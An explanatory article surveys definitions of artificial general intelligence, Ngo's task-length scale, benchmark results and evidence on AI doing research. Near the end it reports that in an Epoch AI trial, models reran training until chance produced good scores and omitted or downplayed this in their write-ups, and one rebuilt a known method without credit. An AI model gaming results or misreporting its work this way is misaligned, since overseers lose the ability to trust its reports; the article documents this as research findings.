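# What artificial general intelligence might be able to do, and how to check claims about it

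## What "AGI" refers to, and where its meaning divides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Nearly everyone who uses the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about which people, which tasks and how close the match has to be. Researchers took up the term around 2002 to distinguish a distant goal from the specialised programs of the day. Companies now use it for what they are trying to build, and lately for things they have built. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both spoke of AGI as having arrived with a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

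### Breadth, skill and independence

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but it can only do arithmetic. Chess programs beat the world's best players but cannot write a letter. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, had the opposite profile. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as general though "barely articulate". They would attempt a sonnet, a tax question or a translation from Welsh, but might do all three badly.

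The range of tasks a system can do (its generality), how well it does them, and whether it can work unsupervised are three separate properties. An autopilot can fly a plane for hours with little attention, but it has no other skill. A chatbot of 2023 could discuss nearly anything, but it did nothing until someone typed. The term "AGI" doesn't distinguish between these properties, so on hearing that AGI has arrived, one person may picture a machine that will take any question, while another pictures one that can work like an employee left alone for a month.

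*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts systems by performance and by generality. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, since users partly choose how much supervision a system gets. The paper's placements below date from September 2023. It measures performance against adults who already have the skill in question, so a program's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

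| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
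| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at a few of them. Its level therefore depends heavily on which tasks are counted, and Morris and colleagues don't provide a list.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious. He doubted that they would remain merely equal to people for long, because a machine with human intelligence would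 never tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. Equalling people therefore probably meant surpassing them. He expected real systems to develop in odd forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term spread through a second coinage, independent of Gubrud's paper, which Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the existing phrase, "strong AI", had two problems. It implied that all other AI was weak, which was an odd description of a champion chess program, and philosophers already used it for the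 thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper a few years later. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problem, since no real system is good at everything, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name "AGI" as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, which had drawn the field towards single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the name as a slight on everyone in the field. Mitchell also describes how the term's meaning has narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as opening doors and doing laundry,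 and common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some of the apparent progress towards AGI therefore came from removing physical tasks from the definition.

The term "AGI" stayed slightly disreputable for years. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg that year, hesitated on stage before saying it, according to a profile on the website of SPE, a petroleum engineers' society. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that made AGI the company's whole purpose.

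### Four families of definition

**Matching an educated person.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The comparison is with one such adult, not the combined expertise of all of them, and physical skills do not count. The paper uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to divide cognition into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. AGI requires 100%, so a system that excels at mathematics but lacks memory would not qualify.

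**Economically valuable work.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". Unlike the previous definition, this one includes autonomy. Morris and colleagues like that it doesn't depend on how a system works internally. However, they object that some of what people call intelligence has no clear economic value, and that a system produces such value only once somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. OpenAI also defines AGI differently in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

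**Learning like a person.** ARC Prize, the foundation behind the *ARC-AGI Series* of puzzle tests, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what the learner already knew, how much experience it got and how much the new tasks differed from earlier ones. If two learners end up equally good at chess, the one who started with less knowledge and played fewer games is more intelligent by this definition. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any given task, which reveals little about how the system would handle a new one.

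Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the word AGI and defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes that this term concerns effects, while AGI and superintelligence concern capabilities. Many narrow systems together could in principle qualify as transformative AI.

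Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, is a different concept from AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined it in 1964 as a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that jefftk (2026) reproduces in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. People often conflate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. The confusion is somewhat understandable, since Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and a system that finally matches people at its weakest skill will probably have far surpassed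 them at its strongest. But evidence that a model beats a typical graduate doesn't show that it beats the best chemist in the world, so anyone checking a claim has to know whether the claimant meant AGI or superintelligence.

### One system, four verdicts

A hypothetical system called Clerk would be AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter. Its makers train it separately for each of several hundred occupations, using millions of hours of recorded work, and attach robots for jobs that involve physical work. Clerk keeps accounts, writes software, settles insurance claims and stocks shelves better than the people who do those jobs now, and it needs no supervision.

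A ten-year-old can learn a newly invented card game in twenty minutes. Clerk needs a month of fresh recordings to learn it, so by ARC Prize's definition it is not AGI, and perhaps not even very intelligent. It also fails the test of Hendrycks and colleagues if it keeps nothing from one day to the next, because storing new long-term memories is one of the ten abilities they test. Whether Clerk is transformative depends on conditions outside the system. If regulators ban it, or its electricity costs more than human staff, it will not bring about a second industrial revolution. A system that learned exactly as fast as a bright teenager but had not yet studied anything would, unlike Clerk, satisfy ARC Prize's definition, but it would be useless to an employer.

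Two people who disagree about whether Clerk is AGI may both be right, because the term is ambiguous and each may be using a different meaning. Two people can disagree in the same way about whether there is a bank nearby, if one means a place to get cash and the other means the side of a river. The remedy is to say which meaning is intended.

Vagueness is a different problem, and that remedy doesn't fix it. "Tall" has one meaning but no exact cutoff. Even if everyone adopted the definition in OpenAI's charter, they would still have to decide whether to measure "most" work by jobs, hours or wages, and whether 51% is enough. They would also have to decide whether the system must outperform average workers or good ones, and whether physical work counts. (Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.) Any line they drew would be partly arbitrary.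 OpenAI's Sam Altman was describing vagueness when he told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, of AGI's arrival.

Setting an exact threshold doesn't remove ambiguity, either. If one person sets a threshold for wages and another sets one for learning speed, they can still mean different things by "AGI".

"Transformative AI" has both problems, though its inventors meant it to be clearer. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that introduced the term, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, in part because it sounds similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that writers have applied the word "transformative" to changes in how companies run, which fall far short of what Karnofsky had in mind. The short definition also doesn't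 specify how large a change must be to count as "comparable" to the invention of farming, though Karnofsky also gives a more detailed definition.

### The argument that AGI arrived in 2023

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists comes from ambiguity of this kind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of that year had achieved "the most important parts" of it. They based this on five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, modalities (text, images, sound), languages, and what they call instructability. Instructability is the most important to their argument. Earlier systems did what engineers had trained them to do, even when that included several tasks. A language model can attempt a task its designers never thought of, given a description or a few worked examples in the prompt. Their example is "equiantonyms",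 pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

They acknowledged that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they compared the models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable, yet which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for anything. In their view, fixing every flaw is the project of building superintelligence. Four academics at the University of California San Diego have since argued in *Nature* that AGI is here, as Johnson reports for the university.

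Morris and colleagues replied that a model needs reliability as well as breadth. A model that can write code, but not dependably correct code, is general but does not perform well enough. They therefore placed the 2023 models at "Emerging", the lowest level in the table above. The two sides agree on what the models could do but disagree about how much skill "AGI" requires. The ENIAC comparison cannot settle that, because ENIAC would not have impressed people in 1945 if its arithmetic had often been wrong.

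Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raises a different objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue more generally that how a system was built doesn't matter if it passes a good test, and that a bad test should be fixed. That only partly answers Bach, because speed of learning is itself an ability that can be tested. But Bach sets a standard that people themselves would not meet, since he wants a system "much more compact than us" that has read far less than people have. ARC Prize's standard, learning as efficiently as people do, is more usable, but it still requires deciding whether a model's initial training counts as its education or as something closer to the evolution that shaped human brains.

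### Uneven abilities, and how to read a score

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so when a person passes a bar exam, examiners can infer a good deal about abilities the exam didn't test. That inference is weak for AI because its abilities are so uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, a kind of profile they call "jagged". Judging by published scores, newer models are much stronger but still uneven. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra as 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

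Each of those tests is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The two percentages do not prove that Astra is worse, relative to people, at the second kind of work than at the first, because AutomationBench might be harder for everyone. Checking this requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and the choice of group matters a great deal. For its second puzzle benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) tested hundreds of people and made sure that at least two had solved each task within two attempts. That shows the tasks are humanly possible, but not that a typical person can do them. For the third benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves Astra made with the number made by the median person tested, a more demanding standard but still far below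 that of an expert.

A score also depends on the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its tasks, memory and tools. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-open problems in mathematics, did so badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI used its own harness, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, Sol finished all six levels. Sol's poor results had come largely from losing track of its earlier work rather than from a lack of intelligence. Astra's overall score likewise rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness.

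## Tasks a general AI should manage, from one second to one month

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, proposed defining AGI on a scale of human working time instead of by the single threshold most definitions use. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. Given one minute per task, most lawyers, most programmers, and most experts in most other kinds of mental work would do worse than a one-minute AGI.

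The time limit applies to the people but not to the AI. Ngo also mostly ignores how much computing power the AI uses, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers.

Ngo extends the scheme to groups by defining a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity cooperating for a year. He also expects any real system to be much stronger at short tasks than at long ones, so the first AI to match experts at 100-minute tasks should be far better than anyone alive at one-minute tasks.

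Ngo compares AI with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Most people cannot program, so a few correct lines of code would make a system "better than most people at programming". He doubts that the exact level of expertise matters much. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that an expert's quick answer can draw on years of work. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, and a chess grandmaster could easily beat GPT-4 with a second's thought. Ngo answered that if an expert has spent a month studying a device, the fair comparison is with an AI that can do that month of study. This approach works better for a project than for a career. His scale stops at one year, at which point an AI would have to beat people at "basically everything". Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year.

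### One second and one minute

Ngo's one-second tasks include recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In 2023 he thought existing systems were already one-second AGIs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of test results but none for grammar, presumably because nobody doubts that the model can judge it.

Vision is a weaker point. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures that ordinary adults could answer within 60 seconds. Astra did best of the eight models tested, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries, but it scored only 27.5% on counting. It also made mistakes that most people would notice at a glance, such as reading a misspelt word as the correctly spelt one and taking a fox looking to the left to be looking at the viewer. The choice of questions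 favours people in two ways, because Su and colleagues removed those that models found easy and those that their human reviewers found hard. Astra's score therefore doesn't mean that it misreads a third of what it sees.

*GestaltBench* (2026), which tests recognition from partial visual cues, includes a more even comparison. Two people recognised 66.7% of 60 items, while three models recognised between 18% and 30%. The human baseline is very small, and the models predate Astra. On one type of item in the wider test, the best model beat the human average by 17 points.

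One of Ngo's one-minute tasks is using Photoshop to blur an image. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tasks, with 500 edits in five free programs, including the image editor GIMP. It gave AI agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step, the same edits with different amounts of help. When the instructions named the tools and the exact settings, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 99% of the edits by operating the program on screen, and GPT-6.1 completed 90%. When the agents saw the desired result and the names of the tools but had to choose the settings themselves, Claude completed 14% and GPT-6.1 completed 33%. Current systems can therefore blur a photo by a stated amount, but they are poor at judging how much blur would make it match another photo. Real requests usually require that judgement. In two online communities where people ask for photo edits, at least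 99% of requests named no tool.

The agents also fail to check their work. In a version of the test where they wrote each edit as code, they could look at the result and revise it up to three times, but both models nearly always stopped after the first attempt. When Yang and colleagues made the models use every attempt, GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 19% to 50%. The published results include no scores for human editors, so a professional with only a minute might often miss the target too.

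Other one-minute tasks look largely solved. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a success rate of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August and 90.2% for the best agent. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. Ngo's examples also include looking up facts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. Most of these facts would take a person far longer than a minute to find.

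### One hour

Ngo puts most tasks in white-collar jobs at this level, including diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of written medical tasks in which another AI model grades the answers. The score is the share of available credit that Astra earned, not the share of patients it would diagnose correctly. OpenAI lists no doctors' score for comparison.

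The evidence on legal work is thin and mixed. In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, says that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does" and notices unsupported assumptions. This is a testimonial from a business partner and includes no measurements. Slightly older models score low on the Legal Agent Benchmark, with 13.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.1% for GPT-5.5 in a table reproduced by CodingFleet. The table includes no score for lawyers.

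Online errands, which Ngo also places at one hour, have been easier to measure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, presents 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against email and bank records, respond to a new email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% with partial credit.

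Scores have since risen a good deal. In late November, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed full completion rates of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. With partial credit, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%. OpenAI published only a partial-credit score for Astra, 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An employer would probably care more about full completion, since an expense claim with one wrong figure is still wrong. But the partial scores suggest that a person could often finish the job faster than starting from scratch, if they could find the mistake.

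### One day and one month

Developing a new app is one of Ngo's one-day tasks, and AI can now often do it. TokenFeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* reports that the model scored 90.35 on Vibe Code Bench, which tests app building. Six months earlier, no model had scored above 20. Connecting several existing systems is harder. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 65.5% of tasks in a test that includes such work. Both scores count the tasks the model passed, but they don't compare it with programmers given a day for each task, as Ngo's definition would require.

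Running a scientific experiment is another one-day task, but the evidence mainly covers the work done on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing from a command line, compared with 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Handling samples and equipment would also require a robot.

Ngo's one-month tasks include founding a startup and writing a large piece of software, such as a new operating system. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, the payments company Stripe says that Fable 5 took one day to complete a migration, a large-scale conversion of existing code, in a codebase of 50 million lines. Stripe estimates that a full team would have needed more than two months, so in Ngo's notation the comparison is with a group of people as well as a length of time.

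A code migration suits AI better than most long tasks, because much of it typically consists of similar changes repeated many times, and programmers can check the new code against the behaviour of the old. A startup's founders have no comparable way to check their work. No published test appears to give AI systems and experienced founders a month each to start a company. Such a test would be hard to score, because a month is too short to tell whether a company is good or just lucky.

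### Why longer tasks should be harder

Ngo gave several reasons to expect AI to struggle as tasks get longer. Staying coherent over time is hard even for people, although he assumes that evolution strongly favoured it in humans. The longer a model works, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and each attempt lasts longer in real time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

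Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld's two-minute tasks, which take about 30 steps each. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same at every step, that implies a 0.6% chance per step. The longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took a closely related model 318 steps on average, so an agent with the same failure rate would complete about 15% of them. Opus 4.8 actually completed 20.6%.

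The close match is partly luck, because the longer tasks also differ in kind. XLANG Lab found that the agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task and guessed when they should have asked the user, but rarely failed at clicking or coding. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. An agent that caught its mistakes would not face the same steady decline, so a system that sometimes makes mistakes could still complete a long task.

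Task length predicts difficulty fairly well on average. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard tasks are from which models solve them, and reports that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from a one-minute task to a ten-minute task therefore adds about as much difficulty as going from one hour to ten hours. This fits Ngo's choice of levels, each many times longer than the last.

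A task that takes a person longer can still be easier for an AI. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher tried to hand over three pieces of their own work to the AI agents available that February. One was to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model, which would take a person several days. The agent produced a working site, though with missing features and wrong results. The agents did worse at copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job of about two hours. One struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes. Newer models are much better at using a computer.

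### Which tasks count as "most"

Like Morris and colleagues, Ngo gives examples for each level but does not list the tasks a system must do. Current models would do very well on a list of one-minute tasks made up mostly of web searches and short pieces of code, but they might fail on one made up mostly of counting objects and matching colours. One reader asked how to classify an AI that performs at the one-second level on some tasks and at the one-day level on others. Another suggested having a language model generate a sample of tasks. This would at least make the selection explicit, but the result would depend on which kinds of mental work that model tends to include.

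Researchers who measure how long a task AI can complete face the same problem. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), such estimates assume that the test tasks are a sample from "some relevant task distribution". The tasks in its data fall into 79 families, and software engineers provided the human completion times. An AI's result on those tasks is good evidence about similar work, but much weaker evidence about therapy or negotiating a business deal, both of which are on Ngo's list.

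For the same reason, success at one long task does not show that a system can do most tasks of that length. In 2023, Byrnes compared two tasks that would each take a person a month. He thought that AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, but that language models would never manage a month of original research on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The research requires building up new concepts that depend on each other, whereas a system can summarise a book in pieces. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would do so over a shorter period than people would otherwise expect. He also thought that Byrnes underestimated what the summary involves, since an expert who spent a month on it would explore how the book's ideas fit together. Stripe's migration is more like the book summary than the lidar research,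 so it does little to settle their disagreement.

### A family doctor's work, by length

Most jobs combine tasks from several levels. The table breaks down some of what a general practitioner does and gives the nearest available evidence about AI.

| Level | Example of a task | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Noticing that a patient is struggling to breathe | The picture questions of Su and colleagues, which do not involve live patients |
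| Minute | Checking whether two drugs interact | Astra's 91.5% at finding facts on the web |
| Hour | Taking a patient's history, examining them and making a diagnosis | Astra's 63.4% on written medical tasks, with no physical examination |
| Day | Finding every patient who takes a recalled drug and arranging replacements | Full completion of 20.6% to 41.7% on shorter office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* |
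| Month or longer | Adjusting a diabetic patient's treatment as new results arrive | Little: most medical tests use fixed cases |

Ngo doesn't specify whether his scheme counts only working time or all the time that passes, and the difference matters in the last row. A doctor might manage someone's blood pressure for a year in six ten-minute appointments. *ADEPTS* (2025), which sorts AI tasks into similar tiers, counts only the time a person spends actively working, so the year of care is a one-hour task by its rule. But much of the difficulty comes from the gaps between appointments, when the patient may stop taking the pills or develop a new illness.

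Most tests of medical AI don't measure how it performs over time. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), which draws on interviews, argues that single questions and fixed cases cannot show how a system adapts as information about a patient accumulates. It recommends giving more weight to errors that stay in the medical record longer. For example, a wrong allergy entry that takes seconds to type can affect prescriptions for decades.

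Even an AI that could do every task in the first three rows would not be a general practitioner. The researcher at Epoch AI expects people to move to the remaining parts of a job as AI takes over the others, and expects that this can continue for a surprisingly long time. A doctor who no longer had to look up drugs or write referral letters could spend the time examining more patients and following them for longer.

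## The largest tasks expected of AGI: research, running a business, physical work

Some predictions about AGI are about tasks much larger than a month of one expert's work, such as curing most diseases or replacing a company's entire research staff. Most of these predictions include at least one event that people could observe, which makes them easier to test than they sound.

### Science at the level of a Nobel Prize winner

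The most detailed prediction is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. It would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", so it could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable people, and would work by itself for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Millions of copies could run at once, separately or in teams, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026. He repeated the definition in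 a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

One item on the list, proving unsolved theorems, was achieved in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day.

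A single famous result could be the best of many attempts, so a count is more informative. In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, judged that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the effect was hard to benchmark. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, later ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people relying heavily on it, had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. This ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI solved, whereas a company that announces ten solved problems may have tried thousands. AI was also not mainly finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

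But proving things is only part of a mathematician's job. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The author still has to think of theorems worth proving, reorganise the arguments and understand them. Mathematicians now know from the Riemann proof that the hypothesis is true, but they mostly don't understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

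Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He says this might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, curing most mental illness, extending the human lifespan to about 150 years, and reducing both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Achieving that cut in ten years would require a fall of about 26% every year, which would show up in health statistics almost immediately.

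The forecast is hard to disprove because the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. If cancer deaths have barely changed by 2036, a defender can say that powerful AI arrived later than people thought, or has not arrived yet. The rate of major discoveries would be an earlier sign. Amodei estimates that biology produces about one discovery a year on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and that AI could raise this rate at least tenfold. But such discoveries can take a long time to recognise. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

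The mathematics of 2026 may be only limited evidence for the claims about biology. Amodei lists slow experiments and missing data among the factors that could hold up even a very intelligent system, and mathematics is nearly free of both. A model can try an argument, find the gap and try again within minutes, while a biologist waits days or weeks for cells to grow, months for results from animals and often years for results from people. If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five of waiting, a system that did the thinking instantly would still need five years to finish it.

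Amodei accepts that experiments take a minimum amount of time, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century's progress in a year. But he argues that AI could still speed up research, because it would direct experiments as well as analyse data, running many in parallel and inventing faster methods. He also argues that good ideas are scarcer than laboratory time, since the same few people make many of the big discoveries, and often could have made them years earlier.

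The proofs do support that last argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle about points spaced one unit apart. It used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Seeing that a bacterial defence could edit human genes was a similar connection, but somebody then had to make it work in living cells, and no proof tests whether AI can do that. The proofs have also had no practical effects so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them.

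### Replacing the people who build AI

Amodei's country of geniuses would presumably include AI researchers, and several companies say they are trying to automate AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has proposed a test of whether they have succeeded. AI research would be fully automated, or nearly so, if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. For example, if its models had been gaining 16 points a year on an index, they would have to keep gaining more than 12. Cotra admits that 25% is arbitrary. The result would also depend on the period measured, since a company could keep progressing for a few months on work its staff had already planned.

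Cotra forecast a 10% chance of this milestone by the end of 2026. She thought progress would more or less stop if a company tried it with the models available when she wrote.

No company is likely to run the experiment, so researchers test parts of the job instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a trial in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used for training, and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements from repeated runs.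 Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 said was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers caught this by checking the work. A company that had dismissed its researchers would have nobody to check, and might spend months building on an improvement that did not exist.

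Newer models had an unfair advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so the models evidently also struggle to make a known idea work. Epoch's standard was a successful paper rather than a typical researcher's work, and many people with the same chips and instructions would probably also fail to invent something as good.

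Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a broader part of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both attempts. Having already answered the questions themselves, the graders may have been reluctant to accept different answers, but they were also well placed to spot weak ones. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says the abilities the agents lacked include creativity and judgement, and plans to repeat the tests to see how quickly better training provides them.

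AI models still had weak judgement in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

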